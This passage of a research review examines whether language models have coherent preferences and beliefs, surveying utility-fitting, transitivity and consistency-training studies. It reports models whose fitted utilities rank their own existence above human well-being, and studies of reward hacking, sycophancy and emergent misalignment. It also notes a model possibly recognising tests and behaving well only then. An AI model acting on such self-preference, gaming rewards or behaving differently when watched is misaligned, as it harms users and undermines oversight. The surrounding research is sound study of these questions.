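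Finally, the researchers check whether the utilities predict choices they left out of the fit. The utility function that fits any policy could not pass this test, so good predictions show a real regularity in the answers. They also support the formula's assumption that an outcome has the same utility whatever the alternative is. This assumption treats staying at home as a single outcome, as Maurice's short list of holidays does.

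### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The larger models chose more decisively, and a single set of utilities described their choices better. The researchers also measured how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, and z over x). Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, while the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

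Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an indecisive model can still have complete preferences. A model that picks each of two outcomes half the time may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap, and the only way to tell is to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then prefers it.

The fitted utilities were sometimes alarming. Some ranked the model's own existence above human well-being, and some were opposed to particular individuals. This can't be detected from the coherence scores, because a model with the opposite ranking would have scored just as well.

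The trend with capability is what we would expect from Omohundro's argument, but the experiment doesn't show that it comes from avoiding losses. The experiment measured capability with a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and a model that understands exam questions better may also be better at recognising that two prompts describe the same choice. Its answers would then become more consistent even if incoherence had never caused it a loss.

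### Small improvements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test using outcomes from the same collection. They took a feature that makes an outcome worth choosing and varied it in seven steps, from least to most attractive. An invented example is a series about a country's newspapers that runs from total censorship to complete freedom. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the series, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step improved on the last. The final set contained 100 of the 146 series.

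If a model prefers a freer press, then making the press freer should never make the model less likely to choose that outcome over an unrelated one, such as a pet parrot. To test this kind of consistency, the researchers compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of seven steps over one unrelated outcome. A curve passed if it never fell. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed.

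When the models compared two steps of the same series directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average, so they did not fail because they disagreed about which step was better. Each model's answers were inconsistent with each other, like those of the academic whose ranking of the contracts goes in a circle.

| Model | Chose the higher step directly | Curves that never fell | Curves with a statistically clear trend |
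|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

A high score in the third column can be misleading, because a flat curve also never falls. A model that ignored the improvements would score 100%, just as an agent indifferent between everything satisfies all four axioms. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's curves were unusually flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a clear trend, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. GLM-4.5 base's score is probably misleadingly low, because the researchers calculated it from the model's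 exact probabilities, where ties are rare and even a tiny dip counts as a failure.

A dip also doesn't have to produce a circular preference. If a model chooses the fourth step over the parrot 90% of the time and the fifth step 85% of the time, its curve fails because of the drop, but the model still usually prefers both steps to the parrot. The 40% of curves that failed therefore can't be compared directly with the 1% of triples that were circular.

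The two studies also look so different because random outcomes are often far apart in value, while neighbouring steps are close together. Suppose a model usually ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but sometimes answers the other way. If it follows its ranking 95% of the time for neighbours and 99% for X and Z, its three answers form a circle about 1% of the time. If the outcomes are so close that those rates fall to 60% and 70%, the answers form a circle 22% of the time.

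Both studies could therefore be right about the same language model. Ajayi and colleagues found that the steps helped predict choices they had not used to fit their model. The fitted model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. The language models seem to have a rough ranking that becomes unreliable when the details matter.

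*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models were partly coherent when they chose between films. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples violated transitivity, and rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted 69% to 83% of the rest.

The new results count against the claim that coherence simply rises with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

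The failures were also concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning off, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

### Working for what one prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether utilities fitted to a model's answers predict anything besides more answers of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (religions, animal species, countries and public policies). In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as those of people of a given nationality. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

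The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared entries written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with entries written for one in the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without seeing which outcome each was written for.

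The judges preferred the entry with the better prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. However, the models could write entries that the judges recognized as better. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction stressing the need to do well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations.

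A model that maximised the fitted utilities would not behave like this. If effort didn't lower its utility, it would do its best for any prize that raised its utility, and the instruction would make no difference. If effort did lower its utility, it would work harder for a better prize. Perhaps the models didn't treat the sponsor as real, or perhaps saving lives in either country was good enough. But they did respond to some prizes, since their entries were worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful.

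This shows that a coherent ranking in one kind of question may not influence behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't make the models incoherent, since someone can prefer one charity to another without writing better essays for it. Other behaviour may follow the ranking more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals.

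In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model chose whether to convert, for example, 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, and then had to convert them. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer. In a third, it chose between tasks from real occupations and began work, but the researchers hadn't told it that they would stop it after 300 tokens (words or parts of words).

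The 20 models shared several preferences. Among tasks with answers of the same length, they were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and strongly favoured questions that the researchers had built from what models write when free to write about anything. A model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A 600-point gap corresponds to choosing the favourite 97% of the time.

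Wang and colleagues present these results as revealed preferences, in contrast to the stated preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured. Wang's team didn't ask the same models to state preferences about the same tasks, so the study can't show how closely stated and revealed preferences agree. It does show a pattern in what models do, at least for the task immediately after the choice.

The cause of the pattern is less clear. A model may choose questions that invite it to write about silence and attention because it likes doing so, or just because it is more likely to continue a text in that direction. The researchers argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences, though they had no models from before the later stages of training to compare. The experiments also don't show that any model chose a task because its preferences were coherent.

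### When two options are the same

In the experiment with questions, circular choices became rarer as models became more capable (correlation −0.67). But many models tend to choose either whichever option comes first or whichever comes second, and researchers have to decide how to handle this.

A model that always answers "A" would look perfectly coherent in one study and as incoherent as random choice in another. Mazeika and colleagues show the model every pair of outcomes in both orders and average the answers, so each outcome would win half the time and the model would appear indifferent to everything. Wang and colleagues randomise the order and count circles in the raw choices. The same model's choices would then be equivalent to coin tosses, and about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form circles.

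Wang and colleagues argue that the circles should count because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever their source. When they left out the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for occupational tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Coherence may therefore improve with capability partly because the order of the options affects better models less.

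Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tried to separate the two effects. Their 12 models chose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For each pair they measured the log-odds of answering "A" in both orders, and took half the difference:

corrected preference = ½ × (log-odds of "A" in the first order − log-odds of "A" in the reversed order)

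Suppose the log-odds of answering "A" are 3 when the safer portfolio is A, and 1 when it is B. After correcting for order, the model's preference for the safer portfolio is 1. But both log-odds are positive, so the model usually answers "A" either way, and would usually buy the riskier portfolio if it came first. A customer may therefore never benefit from the model's consistent preference for the safer portfolio.

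With position removed, the models handled the economic content well. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. When two choices implied a third, the models made the implied choice between 85.7% and 100% of the time. All of them were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster model the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ as

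V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Take one portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. Qwen 3 8B, with β at about 0.003, should take the second, and Ministral 3 8B, with β at about 0.011, should take the first. Both can be coherent, so coherence won't tell an investor which model to use.

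The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. Given two identical portfolios, several models chose the same label almost every time. Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, and checked whether this changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. On their index, where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. The lowest score means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

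Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require a model's odds of choosing one portfolio over another to stay fixed. If the odds fall from 30:1 to 2:1, the model still favours the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking is fairly stable but the strength of preference varies, and that this variation matters mainly when options are close. They acknowledge that their test of whether models prefer higher returns and lower risk also goes beyond coherence, because an agent that enjoys risk can still maximise expected utility.

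All of these studies assume that an option stays the same when it moves from first to second place. The axioms don't require this. If "the safer portfolio, listed first" and "the safer portfolio, listed second" are different outcomes, the model that always answers "A" has perfectly coherent preferences. The assumption is easy to accept because people who ask a model to invest their money don't care about the order of the list. But this justification depends on those people's preferences, and the model's behaviour suggests that order does affect its choices.

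Measurements give reason to doubt that language models always rank moral principles consistently. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models judged conflicts between moral principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices. A single ranking of the principles fitted the model's answers in 36 sets, but in only 8 of those did the model also choose decisively, with a probability of at least 90% each time. Every model had at least one set that no single ranking fitted. A ranking that changes with the order of presentation is probably a mistake, but one that changes with severity may be reasonable, since many people think that loyalty can excuse a small lie but not a serious crime.

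### When two answers come from the same agent

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) measured how often the decisions of several families of models satisfied the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher. When choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, a small reasoning model called Qwen3-4B almost always took whichever had the higher expected value in dollars. Its coherence may therefore come from doing the textbook calculation, which gives everyone the same answer, rather than from preferences of its own.

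Attempts to give the model emotions, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with the feeling to its internal activity, lowered its coherence only modestly. But a prompt describing fear almost completely stopped it from gambling, whatever the expected gain. A prompt describing anger made it gamble more, even when the guaranteed sum was larger than the gamble's expected value.

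The calm model and the frightened model may each be fairly coherent if they are separate agents, but if they are one agent, its preferences between the same gambles contradict each other. Tak and colleagues score each condition separately, so a high score doesn't mean the model will make similar choices after a different prompt.

Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing its coherence only within that role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This restriction is sensible, but it makes coherence easier to achieve. A model that recommended shares as a financial adviser and bonds as a financial journalist would pass, yet a company that used it for both jobs could still lose money trading between shares and bonds.

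*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes circular choices to a model combining several rankings, each of them transitive. Similarly, a board's votes can be circular even when each director's preferences are consistent. The paper uses a statistical method to recover the separate rankings from the combined answers.

If agents can be divided without limit, every answer could come from a different ranking, and no set of answers would be incoherent. Dividing outcomes without limit causes the same problem. The extra rankings are justified only if they predict new answers better than a single ranking does, which is the claim in the paper's title.

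The philosopher Simon Goldstein, one of Wang's co-authors, uses a similar mixture to argue that circles are unavoidable. In Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a language model answers a question by estimating which words are likely to come next. Suppose it has to predict someone's choices between A, B and C, and is unsure how that person ranks them:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
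|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A is above B in the first and third rankings, so the model answers "A" with probability 0.6 when choosing between A and B. Likewise, it chooses B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 each. A model that always gives its most likely answer will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and may pay a small price for each swap. If it instead samples answers according to their probabilities, any two rankings with nonzero probability can be enough to produce a cycle.

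The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different questions come from the same distribution over rankings. Goldstein calls this semantic coherence and considers it part of being ideally rational. The argument also assumes enough uncertainty, because if one ranking has a probability above one half, the most likely answer always agrees with that ranking and the model's choices are transitive.

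The measurements suggest that language models are not uncertain on some questions, although Goldstein expects next-word predictors to remain uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, and Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually gave nearly the same answer each time they were asked. This makes circular preferences rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and a trader needs to find only one to exploit the model. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form about 20.7 million triples, so even if only one triple in a thousand were circular, there would be about 20,000 circles.

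Goldstein's result applies when each question comes in a separate conversation, as it does in most of these experiments. Within a single conversation, the model's input includes its earlier choices, so after choosing A over B and B over C, it can use those choices to choose A over C. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the underlying model from the agent that exists during one conversation. The agent may be coherent even if the model isn't, just as Alice could avoid the trader by sticking to a plan.

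He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system. They would have to make each offer in a separate conversation, because a system that kept a record of its trades and checked it before each new one could notice that it was buying back what it had just sold.

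## What happens when models are trained to be coherent

A developer whose model kept losing money to traders who exploited its circular preferences could try to train those preferences out. This would also test the effects of coherence more directly than comparing different models, which usually differ in many other ways too. The developer could see what else changes as a single model becomes more coherent.

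### Penalties for incoherence

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes a general method for training models to be coherent. The developer generates choice problems, records the model's answers, and calculates a penalty that is zero when the answers are coherent and grows as they become less so. The developer then adds this penalty to the training objective. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, because the penalty depends only on how consistent they are with each other. The paper reports no training run.

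For probabilities, the penalty rests on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. An agent's probabilities fit some probability measure exactly when no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees the agent a loss. The penalty is the largest loss that a trader can guarantee per dollar staked:

L = max over stakes b of [ min over states of Σ bᵢ × (1ᵢ − pᵢ) ], where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and 1ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The trader's stake on the event is bᵢ, which is negative for a bet against it.

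Suppose a model, like the earlier bettor, gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each. The trader bets against both with stakes of −½. If it rains, the trader gains −½ × (1 − 0.6) − ½ × (0 − 0.6) = −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the gain is the same if it stays dry. No other stakes guarantee more, so the penalty is 0.1. This is half the 20 cents the bettor lost on two one-dollar bets, because the stakes are half as large.

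With probabilities p for rain and q for no rain, the penalty is |p + q − 1|/2. Training could remove it by moving the model to 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.4 and 0.6, or to certainty that it will rain. The penalty doesn't favour any of these, just as the academic couldn't tell which contract to sign from learning that their preferences were circular. The penalty also depends on how the developer sets up the problem. If the first question is about rain in Boston and the second is about no rain in New York, 0.6 and 0.6 are coherent.

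For consumer choice, the penalty is 1 minus the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, so the buyer of apples and pears with an index of 0.8 would receive a penalty of 0.2. A model that spent its whole budget on apples at any price would receive no penalty. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on this index in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. That study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so he expects the penalty to have more effect in richer problems and suggests having a second model search for such problems.

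Andrews's penalty for choice under uncertainty tests beliefs and preferences together, using a 2015 result by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 40 cents. A model with $10 buys 12 rain tickets and 7 dry ones. Later, both kinds cost 50 cents, and the model spends $20 on 18 rain tickets and 22 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the model couldn't have afforded the second set the first time.

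No single belief about the chance of rain fits both purchases if we assume that an extra dollar is never worth more to the model when it already has more dollars. At the first prices, the model would buy more rain tickets than dry ones only if it thought rain was at least 60% likely. At equal prices, it would buy more dry tickets than rain ones only if it thought rain was at most 50% likely.

Andrews measures the size of the conflict by how large a difference between amounts must be ignored for the conflict to disappear. Here 18 is about 82% of 22, so the conflict disappears when differences of up to about 18% of the larger amount are ignored. The penalty is therefore 0.18.

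This test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same in any weather. Someone who needs $15 for a taxi when it rains could sensibly make both purchases. Echenique and Saito have a weaker condition that allows for this, and Andrews mentions others that allow people to prefer known risks to unknown ones. To choose among these conditions, the developer has to decide whether a dollar in the rain is the same outcome as a dollar in the sun.

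Andrews says that a model that passed would have some probabilities and some utility function that fit its answers, but that both could be arbitrary. He therefore wants developers to use the penalties to supplement other training.

### Learning from coherent shoppers

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, built coherence into the training examples instead of adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, to predict what people would buy. They trained it on 50,000 simulated shoppers, each of whom made 50 purchases of three goods. A program picked each purchase at random from the bundles that used up the shopper's budget, and picked again if the purchase would make the shopper violate GARP.

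The test used 154 real people from an earlier experiment. The model forecast each person's next choices from their first 35. Its average error for the next choice fell 31%, from 20.5 to 14.1, and its error over longer periods fell by 17% or 18%. When it forecast ten choices ahead, it did better than before for 121 of the 154 people, although only 20 of them satisfied GARP themselves.

It isn't clear whether the improvement came from coherence or from the budgets and prices in the training data. The invented shoppers always spent exactly 100, which was also the budget in the real experiment. On average, they spent about a third of it on each good, so they tended to buy less of whatever was expensive. A model could learn all this from shoppers who chose at random and often violated GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev compare their model with the original Chronos-2 and with random guesses, but not with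 a version trained on incoherent shoppers.

The experiment also measured how well the model predicted other people's choices, not how coherent its own choices would be.

### Making beliefs hold still

A coherent forecaster can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. If it expects to be 80% confident on average tomorrow, it should be 80% confident now. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Drift to Coherence* by having language models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. Those answers were the model's own guesses, so the average probabilities should have stayed the same. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

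Kim and colleagues then trained the early predictions to match the average of later ones, using questions from the CommonsenseQA benchmark. The drift fell sharply on that benchmark and two others. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Calibration error is the typical gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. For every row except those marked "asked once", the prompt also contained five answers the model had given in the ordinary way.

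| | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, untrained, asked once | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy, trained | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Calibration error, untrained, asked once | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| Calibration error, untrained, asked repeatedly | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Calibration error, trained | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

Training hardly changed accuracy. The trained model was better calibrated than the untrained model answering once, but on TinyMMLU it was worse calibrated than the untrained model answering repeatedly. When the prompt included one earlier answer instead of five, the trained model was worse calibrated on two of the three benchmarks than the untrained model answering once.

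A model that is certain of a wrong answer never drifts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct. Coherence also didn't determine the direction of the change, since training the later predictions to match the early ones would have removed the drift too. Kim and colleagues chose to treat the later predictions as the model's real beliefs, and those beliefs came from the pretrained model.

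Developers can also correct a model's forecasts after it has made them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a procedure that replaces related forecasts with ones that reduce the guaranteed loss from betting on them. The corrected forecasts passed the targeted consistency check more often, but they weren't reliably more accurate or reliably better on other consistency checks.

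The rain example suggests why. Changing the probabilities of rain and no rain from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.52 to 0.50, whatever the weather. If the real chance of rain is 90%, changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the expected sum to 0.18, so most of the possible gain comes from knowing about the weather.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, rewarded that kind of knowledge directly. They used language models to turn news stories into forecasting questions, and trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 of them. The model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. Part of the reward was for accuracy. The rest was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance π of being right, this part has an expected value of

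π × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − π) × q² = 2πq − q²

which is highest when q = π. The model therefore does best on this part by reporting the true chance.

Chandak and colleagues report large improvements in the consistency of the model's long-term forecasts, although the reward compares each forecast only with what happened, never with another forecast. Real frequencies are coherent, so forecasts that move towards them tend to become coherent too. If the chance of rain is 60%, this reward favours forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain over the reverse, while the sure-loss penalty treats both pairs as equally good.

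### Choosing what should stay the same

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want consistency to become a general objective of training. They argue that many faults are invisible in any single answer. A model may give a reasonable reply to a question, for example, but a different one when the user mentions an opinion. Their paper makes a case and doesn't report an experiment. In their scheme, the developer writes a function φ that is 0 when the answers to related prompts are consistent and −1 when they aren't. One version of training then maximises

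the usual objective + λ × the average of φ

where λ determines how much consistency counts. Pres and colleagues keep the usual objective because φ alone has trivial solutions. A model could become so cautious that it never said enough to contradict itself.

The developer also has to decide which prompts are related and what their answers should have in common. When a question is factual, Pres and colleagues want the model to give the same answer whatever the user believes. When groups of users have conflicting values, they describe training the model to treat members of the same group alike and members of different groups differently. Requiring consistency doesn't settle whether the user's outlook should affect the answer, just as requiring transitivity didn't settle whether cowardice mattered in Maurice's choice.

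They consider the objection that this just moves the difficulty into writing φ, and reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer. That seems right about comparing answers, but it doesn't help decide which differences between prompts should matter.

The same problem affects a proposal by Ajayi and colleagues to use tests like theirs as a reward signal in future work. A model could earn the full reward by learning to ignore the small improvements that the tests add to each option.

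In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what else changes when a model becomes more consistent. They trained 108 versions of seven open models to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One kind samples three answers and trains the model on the one it assigns the highest probability. Another trains the model on its own revised drafts.

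The effect depended on the fault:

- *Reward hacking*, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, usually declined. The two most effective methods reduced it in about 80% of runs.
- *Emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly more widely, also usually declined. The best two methods reduced it in about three-quarters of runs.
- *Sycophancy*, here a tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, usually grew. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it.
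- *Spurious correlations*, such as treating the word "ambiance" as a clue to a restaurant's rating, showed little systematic change.

Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a kind of inconsistency, because the answer varies with the user's opinion. But a model can follow the rule "agree with the user" as consistently as the rule "work out the answer". Africa and Mani expect consistency training to strengthen faults that are stable and to weaken those that easily disappear when the prompt changes. They prove that methods that pick the highest-scoring answer make a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if the reverse is true.

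In their follow-up tests, training a model on its own answers without selecting among them accounted for much of the decline in the less stable faults, so picking the most consistent answers can't explain that part of the improvement. Selection and revision did contribute to the growth of sycophancy.

Pres and colleagues also suggest that a model under strong pressure to be consistent across many situations might form a stable picture of itself. It could then recognise when people were testing it, and behave well only then. They don't regard this as a decisive objection, because they think a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately would be easier to oversee.

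### Whether consistency can find the truth

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to use consistency to discover what a language model knows. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to assign the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The probe had no labels, and learned only by minimising

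(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, and so rules out giving both statements a probability of 0.5. The researchers hoped that truth would be the feature of the statements that satisfied both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any other yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies these conditions equally well. For example, let p⁺ be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 if it doesn't, and let p⁻ be 1 − p⁺. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof resembles the construction of a utility function for any policy, which Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, used against claims about goal-directed AI.

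The proof doesn't show that training will find such a feature, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added either "banana" or "shed" to each question at random, the probes often learned to tell the two words apart instead of telling true answers from false ones. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often learned what Alice thought. The objective selected for consistency, and which feature the probes found depended on which was most prominent in the model's activity.

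Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) got more useful results in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm labels a set of examples, for instance by marking each of many solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect. It searches for labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another, and penalises logical contradictions, such as marking two solutions correct when they reach different answers to the same problem. Without this penalty, the algorithm could make every label easy to predict by marking every solution correct.

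Models trained on the resulting labels did about as well on tests of maths and truthfulness as models trained on correct labels. When the task was to judge which replies were more helpful and harmless, they did better than models trained on labels from paid human workers.

The method did no better than chance at recovering a preference that Wen and colleagues made up, for poems that mention the sun, because the pretrained model had no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun. The algorithm scores labels by how well they fit together according to the pretrained model, so it can bring out a concept the model already has but can't add a new one. In the maths problems, the contradictions it penalises also depend on the researchers' knowledge that a problem has only one right answer.

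### From beliefs to choices

These results about belief carry over only partly to choice. Chandak and colleagues could reward forecasts by checking them against later events, and Wen and colleagues could compare their labels with correct ones. A developer has no comparable way to check whether a model should prefer A to B without bringing in a standard for what is worth wanting.

Pretraining may also help less with preferences. Writers mostly agree about whether a sum is correct, so a search for labels that fit together has a good chance of finding the correct ones. They disagree about how much freedom is worth giving up for security, so a similar search for preferences might return the view most common in the training text, or the one the model associates with the role in its prompt. Wen and colleagues' labels for helpfulness come closest to a test of preference, but they record the model's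 judgement of which reply people would find better, not which it would choose for itself.

Suppose a model ranks its own existence above human well-being in its answers to one set of questions and below it in its answers to another. A coherence penalty will push the model to settle on one ranking if the developer has treated the two sets as versions of the same choice. Either ranking would bring the penalty to zero, so a developer who wants human well-being to come first has to train for that in another way.
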